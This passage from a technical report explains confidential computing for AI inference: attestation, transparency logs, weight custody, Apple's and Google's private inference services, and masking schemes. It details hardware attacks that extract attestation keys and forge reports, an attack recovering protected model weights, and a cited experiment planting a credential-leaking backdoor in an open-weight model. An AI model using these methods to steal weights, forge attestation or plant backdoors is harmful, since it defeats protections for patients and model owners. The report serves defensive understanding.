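The processor's report covers the CVM but not the GPU. If the host attached a GPU with confidential mode switched off, the note could end up in memory that the host can read. A confidential GPU therefore signs its own report, and the certificates for that report lead back to NVIDIA instead of AMD or Intel.

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* calls the combined check composite attestation. In its Kubernetes design, an agent inside the CVM collects the evidence and contacts an outside key broker, which releases the model's key only after verification. Services that use several enclaves also need a way to attest the whole group.

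Different manufacturers sign the processor's report and the GPU's report, so a further check is needed to establish that the GPU in one report is attached to the CVM in the other. Software inside the CVM does much of this checking. The check can be trusted as long as the processor's report is genuine, because the measurement in that report covers the software. If someone forges the processor's report, a genuine GPU signature is no longer evidence of where the note is going.

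### Where the expected values come from

The value a93f…02 is useless to the hospital until it knows which software produces it. If the model company just announces the number, the hospital is trusting the company again. A reproducible build avoids this because anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same bits and can calculate the measurement that the hardware should report. *AMD SEV-SNP* lists an open-source tool, sev-snp-measure, that calculates this measurement for AMD's CVMs.

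A typical build compiles the program, assembles it into a container image with the libraries it needs, and packages the result as an enclave image. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that all of these steps have to be reproducible. Any one party can then publish its image, and the others build their own copies, compare them with the published one and throw them away. When a build isn't reproducible, the parties can use analysis tools to compare the binary with the source, which takes far more judgement than checking that two files are identical. They can also use an image that an independent organisation has built and checked.

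Reproducibility doesn't help if everyone uses the same compromised compiler, because everyone then builds the same compromised program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 talk showing that the setup for building SGX enclaves fetched tools over an unencrypted connection. An attacker on the network could have replaced the tools.

The hospital is unlikely to rebuild the service every time it changes, but a public log of approved software lets it benefit from the work of people who do. The model company adds the measurement of each release to the log, which nobody can edit without being noticed, and the hospital's software refuses any measurement that isn't in the log.

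Such logs usually use a hash tree. The log's operator hashes neighbouring entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one root hash remains. To prove that release 4.2 is in the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, about 20 hashes for a million entries, and the hospital recomputes the root. A similar proof shows that today's log extends yesterday's, with no entry removed or altered.

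A public log can't prevent the model company from approving malicious software, but it makes this hard to do in secret. If the company gave one hospital a special version that copies its notes, the entry for that version would stay in public view. Someone still has to check the entries, and each entry has to lead to source code that they can read and rebuild. The log's operator could also show the hospital one list and everyone else another, so readers need to compare root hashes with each other.

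Few products share a format for all this evidence. In August, the confidential computing company OPAQUE announced a shared format called TRACE with AMD, Intel and others (OPAQUE, 2026). It combines existing standards for attestation, public logs and the origin of software.

### What a genuine signature leaves open

The launch measurement covers only what the CVM contained when it started, so it doesn't change if the service downloads a plug-in an hour later. In some CVMs it covers little more than the firmware that starts the operating system, so each stage has to hash the next one before running it. Hardware provides extra registers, which Arm calls Realm Extensible Measurements, for these later hashes. Software adds each hash with the same chaining formula used at launch. This works only while approved software does the recording, because an attacker who takes over a running program won't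 record his own code.

Bugs are part of the measured code. A parser that lets a malformed note overwrite memory has the same measurement before and after someone exploits it. NVIDIA lists application vulnerabilities among the risks its architecture does not cover.

Approved code may also send data out by design. A service might write whole notes to a diagnostic log, and its attestation report would still be valid. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* makes the same point about weights. If the approved application has a function for exporting them, attestation doesn't remove it, so someone has to read the code to find out. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that Cohere plans to publish its full serving software so that independent auditors can confirm it doesn't log, export or leak data. Until it does, a customer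 can check that Cohere's approved software is running but has to trust Cohere's account of what it does.

The weights are easy to overlook because a generic loader has the same launch measurement whichever model it loads. If the model company swaps in a smaller model, the hospital still sees a93f…02. The report covers the weights only if the loader hashes them and adds the hash to the report, or if the measured configuration contains the only hash the loader will accept.

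Testing a model is a poor way to establish which file it is, because tests show only how it behaves. Joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA, covered in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), therefore advises companies to verify a cryptographic signature on a model file before they test it. The article also describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to plant a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The altered model gave away a project's credentials when it met a trigger that ordinary tests would be unlikely to include. A signature would expose the altered copy, but not a backdoor planted by the original publisher. An enclave can also sign the results of tests it runs on a model, which is a separate kind of claim.

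### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open specification that ties a model's identity to the conditions for unlocking it. It is for companies that want to install a secret model on a customer's own machines, such as the hospital's servers. A contract can forbid the hospital from copying the weights, but the company has no technical way to enforce this ban once an unencrypted copy has left its data centre.

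The manifest lists the weights, the measurements of the serving software that may open them, and the hardware evidence the software must present. The model's builder and a custodian, who runs the key broker, both sign it. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, the broker first issues a single-use challenge. The enclave returns evidence from the processor, and from the GPU if the manifest requires it. This evidence covers the challenge, the measurement and a transport key. The broker checks the certificates, signatures, revocation status and freshness, then encrypts the model's key so that only that enclave can decrypt it.

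The permission expires, so the enclave must renew it on a set schedule. If it fails to, it must stop serving and erase its key. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, notes in his Agentic AI Foundation article on the manifest that marking a key as erased in a Python program does not establish that the machine has wiped it from memory.

Siddique ran the public example for the article. The broker released a key to the approved serving measurement and refused it to a modified one. The example uses invented attestation evidence and a placeholder key, so it tests only the broker's decision, not the hardware. All 91 test cases that come with the software also passed. They cover the manifest's signatures, key release, custody while the model runs, and models derived from other models. The suite uses synthetic root certificates for the processor reports and doesn't test the cryptographic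 verification of GPU reports. Siddique describes it as a self-test, not an independent certification.

OPAQUE told Help Net Security that it had also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers at Microsoft and Google. This is stronger evidence than the test suite, but OPAQUE wrote the standard, and a builder would still need to repeat the test on the machines it intends to use. Even with a perfect implementation, according to Help Net Security, the broker cannot tell a signature made by a processor from one made with a key that an attacker has extracted from that processor.

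### Extracting keys through the memory slot

In October 2025, researchers published three attacks on protected memory that use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap and TEE.fail, and a team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM.

| Attack | Affected products | Memory | Cost of hardware | What the attacker gains |
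|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR4 | under €50 | Access to protected memory, and the ability to corrupt it or restore old contents |
| WireTap | Intel SGX | DDR4 | under $1,000 | An SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP; NVIDIA's confidential mode indirectly | DDR5 | under $1,000 | An Intel key that certifies attestation keys; signing keys from inside an AMD CVM |

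*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the same weakness. The processor's memory encryption depends only on the key, the address and the data, so if an enclave writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears on the wires both times. Intel's earlier SGX processors for personal computers varied the encryption with every write and resisted this kind of attack.

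Battering RAM exploits this by moving ciphertext around. Its interposer makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so the attacker can reach protected data through an address the processor lets them use. Intel and AMD added software defences after a related attack in 2024, but the new interposer redirects addresses only after someone flips a switch, according to the researchers quoted in The Hacker News (2025). Until then, the memory looks normal, even to start-up checks. KU Leuven says the attacker needs only limited physical access to the server's motherboard.

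WireTap and TEE.fail record the ciphertext without tampering with the memory. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes a device built from second-hand electronics. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, which made it easy to dismiss the threat. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended the method to newer memory using tweezers, simple soldering irons and an outdated logic analyser, which records electrical signals.

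Their analyser could watch only one memory channel, while Intel requires at least eight memory modules for SGX or TDX. They worked out which addresses each module holds and changed the operating system's kernel to place the target data on the channel they were watching. They also flushed the processor's caches to force it to fetch the data from memory, and controlled the enclave's progress so that they knew which step each recording came from. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that the attack takes three minutes. Taking over the kernel would be difficult for an outsider who only had physical access to the machine, but a cloud provider already controls it.

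The target was a small enclave that Intel supplies with its processors. It holds the Provisioning Certification Key, which certifies the keys that sign reports. To sign, the enclave generates a random secret number k and multiplies a fixed point on an elliptic curve by k. To save time, it computes a table of multiples of the point and looks up one entry for each group of bits in k. Chuang and colleagues built a dictionary of the ciphertexts of the table's entries and used it to recognise each entry as the enclave looked it up. Each match revealed a few bits of k.

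Knowing k is enough to find the private key d. The two numbers in a signature, r and s, satisfy

s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n

where h is the hash of the signed message and n is a public constant. Anyone who has k can rearrange this:

d = r⁻¹(s·k − h) mod n

One signature was enough.

### Why a false report looks genuine

Intel's certificate for the stolen key is real. Chuang and colleagues took the key from a machine with the status UpToDate, which Intel's system gives to fully patched processors. An attacker with this key can certify their own attestation key and use it to sign any report.

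The attacker could copy a93f…02 into the measurement field, write that debug mode is off, and include the hash of the hospital's challenge and his own public key. The hospital's software would verify the signatures, recompute the hash and compare the fields, and every check would succeed. The hospital would then encrypt its notes to a program on an ordinary computer with no TEE. The attacker doesn't need access to the hospital's usual server, because a signing key from any accepted processor would work. The same forged report could cause a KMS to release the model's weights.

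Chuang and colleagues tested this against dstack, Phala Network's software for running programs in TDX. They ran a chat interface for a language model without TEE protection and still passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a report from a GPU in a different computer. The GPU's report was genuine, but only the processor's report could have shown where that GPU was, and they had forged it.

Researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, running inside a confidential virtual machine (CVM) on AMD's Zen 5 processors. AMD's ciphertext hiding stops the hypervisor from reading the ciphertext, but it does not stop a device attached to the memory slot from doing so.

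The software-only attack on AMD's attestation keys, mentioned earlier, worked on an older generation of chips called Milan, and guarding the data centre would not have prevented it. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, researchers ran their own code on the chip's security processor by exploiting a flaw in how it decrypts firmware. They then read the root secret behind the attestation keys through a badly protected controller. AMD derives each attestation key from that secret and the firmware's version number, so an attacker who has the secret can sign as a fully patched chip.

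### The manufacturers' position and RAND's

Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors and the Xeon 6 among the platforms the research covers. In it, Intel says the research does not change its earlier statement that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. Chuang and colleagues report that AMD takes the same view. Intel also told them that no microcode update can change the memory encryption of its current processors. The older, stronger design supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory, and Intel gave it up to reach 1 TB. A large model needs that space, so going back to the old design is not an option.

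The manufacturers have a case, because they designed these products for data centres, where the operator controls who enters the building, and an intruder who breaks in over the internet can't attach anything to a memory slot. For a hospital that worries mainly about remote intruders, the technology still works as intended. The argument doesn't cover a bribed technician or a dishonest provider, and it is weaker still on the hospital's own premises, where the model company wants protection from the people who hold the keys to the server room. Ferro and colleagues plan their realms for edge devices that strangers can physically reach, yet they too assume that the attacker has no equipment for probing the internal connections.

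By contrast, RAND's two highest security levels, SL4 and SL5, which account for attackers as capable as states, call for a TEE that protects against physical attacks and keeps the key to the weights inside. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the TEE must also run only code that has been specified in advance, audited and signed.

A state-sponsored group can easily afford a $1,000 device. A processor whose manufacturer excludes such devices from its threat model therefore can't meet RAND's first requirement alone, and the developer has to add physical security, such as locked cages and supervised maintenance. The rule about keys doesn't solve this problem, because if the KMS runs inside the TEE and keeps its key in encrypted memory, the key depends on the same memory encryption that the interposers defeated. Guarding the data centre may not be enough either, because an attacker could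 fit the device before the server arrives. The Hacker News (2025) names the supply chain as one way to install the WireTap interposer.

### Revocation and proof of location

A manufacturer that learns of a stolen key can revoke its certificate, and every hospital or KMS that checks the revocation list will then reject reports signed with that key. The theft is hard to detect, because a careful attacker uses the key rarely and leaves no trace in the reports he signs. Revocation also can't recover weights that an attacker has already decrypted, and neither can a broker's refusal to renew a permission.

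The company must also revoke faulty software releases by removing their measurements from both the KMS policy and the list that the hospital's software accepts. A withdrawn release can still produce a valid report, so leaving its measurement in either place allows what Pattern Labs and Anthropic call a "bring your own vulnerable enclave" attack.

The other remedy is to check where the processor is. Chuang and colleagues say that operators of TEE services appear to have moved in this direction since the disclosure. Some want evidence that the hardware is in a secure cloud data centre, which is also the aim of *Proof of Cloud* (2025). A stricter version accepts only individual processors on an approved list. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation endorse the machines it is responsible for, on the grounds that an interposer is hard to install in a tightly guarded data centre. The hospital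 could then compare the chip identifier in each report with a signed list and reject a key that someone had extracted at home from a second-hand server.

These checks would have stopped the cheapest version of the attack, in which a hobbyist buys a server, extracts its key and joins a network that accepts any valid report. They do less against an insider. If a technician extracts a listed processor's key, or someone extracted it before the data centre installed the processor, forged reports will carry an approved identifier wherever they are produced. The hospital also has to trust whoever keeps the list. If that is the cloud provider, the hospital must again place some of the trust in it that attestation was meant to remove. An outside organisation could keep the list, but it would need regular access to the building to check that nobody had opened the machines.

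## Private inference services in operation

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for AI features that need a larger model than a phone or laptop can run. It now serves hundreds of millions of users, according to *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a doctor at the hospital asks her iPhone to summarise a patient note. Apple wrote the phone's software, owns the model, runs the server and designed its chip. In the earlier examples, separate companies held these roles and could check one another.

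Dittmar and colleagues traced requests from a Mac and found that summaries, tables and suggested e-mail replies use PCC, while proofreading and image generation run on the device. Software on the device makes this choice without notifying the user, and no setting keeps every request local.

### How the phone chooses a server

PCC's original servers, called nodes, use Apple's own chips and a cut-down version of the iPhone's operating system. Each chip has a Secure Enclave, which is a separate security processor and not an enclave in the sense used so far. The attestation covers all the code on a node, which Apple doesn't divide into a protected part and an untrusted host.

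According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the phone first asks a load balancer, a server that spreads work across machines, for nodes that are likely to be free, and receives a small selection. For each node, the phone checks a certificate from Apple and compares the attested measurements with the releases in a public log. It then encrypts the doctor's note so that only the nodes that passed can decrypt it. The load balancer receives some routing details, such as which model the request needs, but never has a key to the note.

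Apple certifies each server to guard against tampering before it arrives at the data centre. At the factory, Apple takes high-resolution images of the server's components, seals the case and activates a tamper switch. Staff inspect the server again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple (2026) has published an audit of this provisioning process by the accountants Ernst & Young, covering May 2025 to April 2026. Each server must pass five checks before an offline system signs its certificate, and several people must take part in the process. The auditors concluded that Apple's controls were effective. They did not assess the AI service or physical security at the three outside companies that house some of the equipment. The report's terms also bar the general public from relying on it.

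### Separating requests from identities

Apple has to confirm that each request comes from an eligible device, and it wants to limit how many requests each device makes. PCC does this with blind signatures, which let a server sign a token without seeing it. Attaching the doctor's account name to each request would also work, but it would link her to every note she summarises.

In the basic RSA version, the server has a public key (N, e) and a private exponent d. The phone creates a token t, picks a secret random number r, and sends

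t′ = t · rᵉ mod N

The server signs what it received:

s′ = (t′)ᵈ = tᵈ · r mod N

The phone divides by r to get tᵈ, a valid signature on t. When the phone later presents t, the server can verify its own signature but can't match it to the request it signed. Real systems use a padded hash of the token in place of t.

PCC uses blind signatures twice. An identity service that knows the doctor's account blindly signs a long-lived token-granting token. The phone later presents that token to a separate service, which returns a batch of blindly signed one-time tokens. Each request carries a one-time token outside the encryption, where a gateway can check it, and the token-granting token inside, where only the node can read it.

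The phone's network address could still identify the doctor, so another company relays the traffic. The relay receives the address but can't decrypt the request, and the node decrypts the request without receiving the address. This protection fails if Apple and the relay company compare records. It also doesn't hide the names in a note that names the patient and is signed by the doctor.

Anonymous routing also limits the damage from physical attacks. Intel and AMD exclude memory interposers from their threat models, whereas Apple assumes that a skilled attacker with physical access might extract data from a node. Apple therefore aims to limit what an attacker gains by compromising one. The load balancer lacks the information to steer a particular doctor's requests to a compromised node, and because the phone encrypts each request for only a few nodes, one compromised node can read only a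 small share of the traffic.

### What a node retains

The node has to decrypt the note to summarise it. As Dittmar and colleagues point out, no cryptographic protocol can then force the node to delete the decrypted text, so deletion depends on the node's software.

Apple uses several layers of protection to keep user data from remaining on a node or leaking from it. The inference process deletes a request's data when it finishes, and the node periodically recycles the memory spaces that handled user data in case any remains. The Secure Enclave creates new random keys for the storage volume at each restart and doesn't save them, so data written before a restart can't be read afterwards. Nodes have no remote shell or general-purpose logging. Only predefined records and metrics can leave a node, and staff can't load extra tools during an outage.

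For their benchmarks, Dittmar and colleagues sent more than 40,000 requests and found that answers did not depend on earlier requests. This is consistent with deletion but only weak evidence for it, because a node that secretly copied every note to another machine would give the same answers.

### What outsiders can inspect

Apple promises to publish the software image of every production release within 90 days of adding it to the log, or sooner if the relevant software update comes out first. Phones rely on the log entry, so a release could apparently handle notes for weeks before outsiders can examine its code.

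Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes the tools for examining a release. Anyone with a suitable Mac can check the log's consistency, download a release, start it in a virtual machine and run demonstration models on it. Researchers can also modify and debug this copy. Apple has published the source code of some important components, including the program that builds and checks attestations and the filter on a node's outgoing logs. It offers up to $1 million for an attack that runs arbitrary code with arbitrary privileges, and up to $250,000 for remote access to a user's request data outside the trust boundary.

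Researchers still can't rebuild a release from source because much of the source is missing and the builds are not reproducible. The binaries also lack the function names that would make them easier to read. The security company Trail of Bits raised a more basic objection in *PCC* (2024), arguing that the attestation gives users limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. An outsider can establish what a published release does, but has to rely on Apple's hardware and certificates to know that a particular node is running it.

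### What reverse engineering found

Dittmar and colleagues analysed the software on a Mac whose protections they had disabled, then confirmed the implementation on a research iPhone. The devices used the published protocol. The researchers next altered the tokens stored on the Mac to see what Apple's servers would accept.

The same one-time token worked between two and five times before the servers refused it. Tokens copied from another Mac also worked, even when the researchers combined one machine's one-time tokens with the other's token-granting token. Apple had said in its documentation the server verifies that the two belong together. A node also accepted a token-granting token after the researchers had overwritten its signature with zeros. The signature check exists in Apple's published source code but does not appear to be active.

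These faults don't give unauthorised users access to PCC, because every request still needs a valid one-time token. The missing signature check could matter later, because Apple includes the token-granting token so that it can act against future abuse, and an attacker who can alter that token might avoid being blocked.

Another finding concerns privacy. A one-time token contains a number that should be random, but Apple computes it as

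nonce = SHA-256(token-granting token ‖ salt)

Anyone with the salt and both tokens can therefore tell which requests belong together. Only the node processing a request receives all three, so a compromised node could group the requests it handles by device. It could probably do so even without the salt, since a phone sends the same token-granting token with many requests. The attacker would then have a set of notes from one unnamed doctor, though her name might well appear in the notes.

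The researchers reported all their findings to Apple before publication. Apple clarified its documentation but did not change the protocol or the checks. The inactive signature check also shows the limits of publishing source code without reproducible builds, since the researchers learned how the deployed service behaved only by experimenting on it.

### Apple's service on Google's machines

In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google Cloud for demanding tasks such as complex reasoning and tool use. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists the hardware as Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode and Google's Titan security chip. NVIDIA says the GPUs are from its Blackwell generation.

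Apple partly answers the objection from Trail of Bits by requiring attestation from at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak user data if compromised. An Intel key stolen with an interposer should therefore not be enough to impersonate a node. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the service, which addresses the problem of a genuine processor in an unauthorised location.

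Apple counts the firmware and the host's software as part of the TCB because it does not treat the virtual machine's boundary as sufficient. It applies its rules on publication and administrator access to them as well. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) report in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google built an open-source host stack for this purpose. Inside the service, a dedicated process does the first parsing of network data, and a separate CVM with no outside inputs holds the attested keys, so a bug in the parser should not expose the keys directly.

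Apple says it will publish all the binaries and give researchers access to live nodes in a research mode. The service started without some of its protections, which Apple planned to phase in over a summer preview period. Dittmar and colleagues ran their experiments before this expansion, so their results apply to the service on Apple's own chips.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025. Its first uses were Magic Cue, which makes suggestions on Pixel 10 phones, and summaries in the Recorder app, according to Google's *Private AI Compute*. The models run on Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), chips that serve the same purpose as GPUs. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes the TPU platform as hardened, with no shell access, and calls its protection comparable to that of a typical TEE. The servers around the platform run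 in AMD-based CVMs.

If the doctor used a Pixel, the transcript of her recording would pass through several of these servers. A front-end server receives it, a second chooses a TPU platform, and a third filters the model's response for breaches of Google's policies and copyrighted text. Each connection is encrypted, and each server checks the credentials of the next.

In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) explain who holds the keys in Google's system. They are consultants at NCC Group, a security company that Google hired to review it. The phone has the front end's public key built in, and a Google service called Keystore holds the private key. Keystore decrypts for the front end only if the front end has a signed authorisation from Borg Prime, which manages all the tasks on Google's network. Borg Prime issues this authorisation after checking the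 server's attestation. An iPhone compares a node's measurements with a public log itself, whereas the Pixel, according to the review, relies on Google's internal systems to have done so.

Google publishes cryptographic digests of the server programs but not the programs themselves. An outsider can use a digest to recognise a known file, but not to learn what the file does. Google promised that later releases would let experts inspect the attestation evidence and make more code and binaries available.

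Google's anonymous routing resembles Apple's, with blindly signed tokens and relays run by Cloudflare and Fastly. Anderson and colleagues add that the phone negotiates a new session for each prompt, so Google can't use the session to link prompts.

### NCC Group's review

Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the work, including 15 on the public summary. They reviewed the overall architecture, the front end's source code, the encrypted connection to the phone, the relay, the transparency log and the rules on what data may leave. Their scope excluded the underlying AMD platform, the phone apps and the implementation of the encryption protocol Google uses between its servers.

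The most serious privacy finding was that someone might identify a user by comparing the timing of events at the relay, although NCC Group rated this hard to exploit. Google replied that traffic from many users adds enough noise to prevent it, and announced no change. Two other faults let an attacker exhaust a server's memory, and Google was developing fixes for both. Google was also designing a fix for the encrypted session protocol, which did not verify a complete record of its messages. NCC Group rated the overall risk as low but could not determine whether anyone could exploit the omission.

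The consultants relied on Google for some of the evidence. To check that a crash would not write users' data to disk, they watched three programs crash on a shared screen and saw no memory dump. But the crash tool displayed the programs' error output, which could contain private data. Google said that it automatically removes all variable text from such output, but the consultants could not verify this. They also had no practical way to confirm that only those three programs handle raw user data.

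### OpenPcc

The academic design *OpenPcc* uses hardware anyone can buy. It is separate from OpenPCC, an open-source framework that InfoQ (2025) had already found on GitHub. *OpenPcc* (2026) compares six earlier designs and finds none that an outside company could rebuild from source, attest and run as a complete service.

Its prototype runs Llama-3 8B in a TDX virtual machine with one H100. The attestation exchange works as described earlier, except that the node keeps the same key pair until it restarts, and Intel's attestation service checks the evidence from the processor and the GPU together and signs a single token for the client to verify. A gateway forwards messages and stores recent tokens but can't decrypt anything. Outside the tests, a third-party relay would hide the client's address.

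Collecting and checking the attestation takes about two seconds, so the client reuses the result until the token expires, after about five minutes. Compared with the same service without protection, the wait for the first word rose by a median of 6.7 per cent, and generation speed fell by a median of 3.8 per cent. The client, gateway and node all ran on one machine, so these figures leave out the relay and any real network. Reusing the session key lets the node link a user's prompts during those five minutes, which Google's design avoids.

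The prototype's client checks less than the paper's security analysis assumes. It accepts processors that Intel reports as out of date, so it could admit machines that lack current security patches. The paper says that altered application code would fail the measurement check, but it lists only one TDX measurement that the client checks, which covers the virtual machine's firmware. If the client checks no others, an operator could change the program that handles prompts and still pass. A builder could tighten both checks without changing the design.

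### Could the operator single out one user?

An operator might want to give only one doctor a version of the service that copies her notes, perhaps under a court order. The designs make this difficult in different ways.

| | PCC on Apple chips | PCC on Google Cloud | Google's Private AI Compute | *OpenPcc* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for the hardware | Apple | At least two independent vendors for sensitive components | AMD for processors, Google for TPUs | Intel and NVIDIA |
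| Where the decryption key is | The node's Secure Enclave | A separate CVM | Google's Keystore | The inference CVM |
| Who checks the software | The user's device, against a public log | The user's device, which accepts only software Apple has approved | Borg Prime, inside Google | The user's client, using a token signed by Intel |
| What the operator publishes | Binaries and some source | Binaries promised, with an open-source host stack | Digests of binaries | Source code for a prototype |
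| Is the AI chip inside the boundary? | Yes | Yes, Blackwell GPUs | Yes, Google's TPUs | Yes, one H100 |
| How the operator could run altered software | List it in the public log, or misuse Apple's own hardware keys | List it publicly, or defeat two vendors' attestation | Have Borg Prime authorise it | Change code that the client does not measure |

Apple would have to put the special version in a log that researchers read, or use its control of the hardware keys to certify a false node. Anonymous routing would also make it hard to send the targeted doctor's requests there.

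Anderson and colleagues describe how Google could obtain user data more easily by having Borg Prime authorise a modified front end that sends a copy elsewhere. Only the relay would then protect a particular user. They consider the system strong against a single dishonest employee because internal procedures prevent one person from altering Borg Prime, Keystore or the TPUs. They also argue that a company that designs its own AI chips can always extract data from them, and they know of no commercially reasonable protection that Google left out. Their argument is reasonable for the chips, but Google could still publish its binaries and let phones check the attestation directly, as Apple does.

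*OpenPcc* is inconsistent about whether Google separates the operator from the party that vouches for the hardware. Its comparison table lists them as separate, but its text describes Google as both. The text is closer to NCC Group's description, at least for the TPUs.

Apple and Google also write the operating systems of the phones that make these checks. A maliciously altered update sent to one phone could skip the attestation or copy the note before encrypting it, and nothing on the servers would show that this had happened.

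## Splitting a model or a service into trusted and untrusted parts

An enclave keeps outsiders away from the note and the weights, but every program inside may be able to read them and send them elsewhere. *RealmEye* (Qu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes this danger for a language model running in an Arm realm. An attacker gets in through a flaw in a network service or a tampered software package, then takes control of the realm's operating system, installs a rootkit (software that hides an intruder's activity) and copies out the weights. The hypervisor could find the attacker on an ordinary cloud machine by scanning the virtual machine's memory, but the hardware blocks such scans in a realm, so the isolation also hides the attacker from the realm's owner.

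Qu and colleagues move the scan into the RMM, the firmware that can already read a realm's memory. The RMM chooses when to scan, because a malicious hypervisor with advance notice could warn the intruder to restore a clean-looking system first. On Arm's simulator, the scanner detected processes hidden by a real rootkit and the rootkit's changes to the system-call table. But a scan can only find intruders after they have broken in, whereas dividing the service into parts limits beforehand what each part can read or send.

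The division has to provide both confidentiality, which stops others from reading a component's memory, and encapsulation, which stops a component from sending out the data it has been given. *Tyche* (Ghosn, Qian et al., 2025) points out that enclaves provide confidentiality but leave encapsulation to the customer. Suppose the hospital runs its software in one enclave and the model company runs the model in another, and the two attest each other before exchanging encrypted messages. Once the note reaches the model's enclave, the software there can forward it to anyone. The hospital would have to trust or verify all of that software, which Ghosn and colleagues consider unrealistic for proprietary code that changes often and runs on a full operating system.

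Designers have divided both the model's arithmetic and the software that runs it.

### Masking the data sent to a GPU

Early enclaves were too small for a large model, and ordinary GPUs offered no protection. Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi (2022), in *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing*, therefore propose future work on partitioned execution, where an enclave does part of the computation and untrusted hardware does the rest. The crudest version keeps the most sensitive layers in the enclave. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, reject this approach because it protects only part of the model and makes poor use of the GPU.

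Masking lets the GPU do the heavy arithmetic on disguised numbers. *Slalom* (2018) is an early source of the idea. Most of the work in a language model is multiplying a table of intermediate values, E, by a table of weights, W. The enclave adds random noise M to E and sends the sum to the GPU, which computes

(E + M)W = EW + MW

The enclave subtracts MW to get the answer. With single numbers, if E is 5, W is 3 and M is 40, the GPU receives 5 + 40 = 45 and returns 45 × 3 = 135, and the enclave subtracts 40 × 3 = 120 to get 15. The enclave has to do the other steps itself, such as the softmax in the attention mechanism, because a simple subtraction doesn't remove the noise from their results.

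For the mask to hide E completely, the system has to work with whole numbers modulo a large prime and never reuse a random mask. Calculating MW for a fresh M takes as much multiplication as calculating EW, so an enclave that did this every time would save no computation.

### Talaria

*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents Talaria, a design meant for a hospital that uses a model on the model company's own servers. The hospital controls a CVM there, and the company keeps its weights on ordinary GPUs. The CVM performs every step that doesn't involve weights, including choosing each token, and stores the cached values from earlier tokens. It sends only masked values to the GPUs.

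To avoid calculating MW from scratch, the CVM first generates a fixed table P with m rows and d columns, where d is the width of the model's internal vectors and m is smaller. It sends P to the GPU and stores the result, PW. For each new token it picks a fresh secret table S and uses the mask M = SP. It can then remove the noise without knowing W:

EW = (E + SP)W − S(PW)

The hospital's CVM has P and PW, but they give only m equations for the d unknowns in each column of W, so infinitely many sets of weights fit them.

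Huang and colleagues tested Talaria with an attack called TokenInfer, which trains a classifier to guess the text from intermediate values. They trained it on 80 per cent of each of four datasets and applied it to the first attention layer, where it works best. Without protection, the attack recovered an average of 97.56 per cent of the tokens in prompts and 97.51 per cent in responses. With Talaria, the rates fell to 1.34 and 1.25 per cent. On a dataset of patient notes, the rate for prompts fell from 98.64 to 1.53 per cent. The masking did not change the model's answers.

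With up to 32 clients, Talaria was also faster than running a separate confidential copy of the whole model for each client, and its lead grew with the number of clients. Apple's and Google's services avoid that duplication by letting many users share servers that the company runs. Talaria's speed advantage therefore matters mainly to a customer who insists on controlling the CVM.

### Noise that isn't random enough

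Saini and colleagues measured how slow fresh noise is. They ran part of the work for Llama-3 8B in an SGX enclave and the rest on an A100 GPU. With a 128-token prompt, the first token took 187 seconds when the enclave calculated the noise's effect each time. It took 3.61 seconds when the enclave stored a few noise vectors with their effects and mixed them in random proportions:

m = α₁n₁ + α₂n₂ + … + α_K n_K

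The secure method was 37 to 55 times slower across the tests, which explains why a designer would choose the stored vectors. The drawback is that every mixture stays within the small space spanned by those K vectors. With ten vectors, every mask for this model lies in a 10-dimensional subspace of a 14,336-dimensional space.

They exploited this in a simulation based on TransLinkGuard, a scheme for installing a secret model on a customer's machine. The company shuffles the weights into a secret order, and the enclave masks the intermediate values and shuffles them to match. The customer controls everything outside the enclave and wants to learn the order.

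He first sends the enclave slightly more than K vectors of zeros. The replies are pure noise, so he learns the slice that contains all the noise and can build a filter that removes anything in it. Then he sends a vector with a 1 in one position and zeros everywhere else, filters the reply, and sees where the 1 went. Repeating this for every position reveals the whole order.

Recovering the secret order for one layer of Llama-3 8B took 14,346 queries and about 6.2 minutes, while a layer of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 took about 101 minutes. The reconstructed 8B model scored the same as the original on a mathematics test. It ran at 240 tokens a second instead of 18 because the attacker no longer needed the enclave. Storing more noise vectors, or mixing a random subset each time, slowed the attack but did not prevent it.

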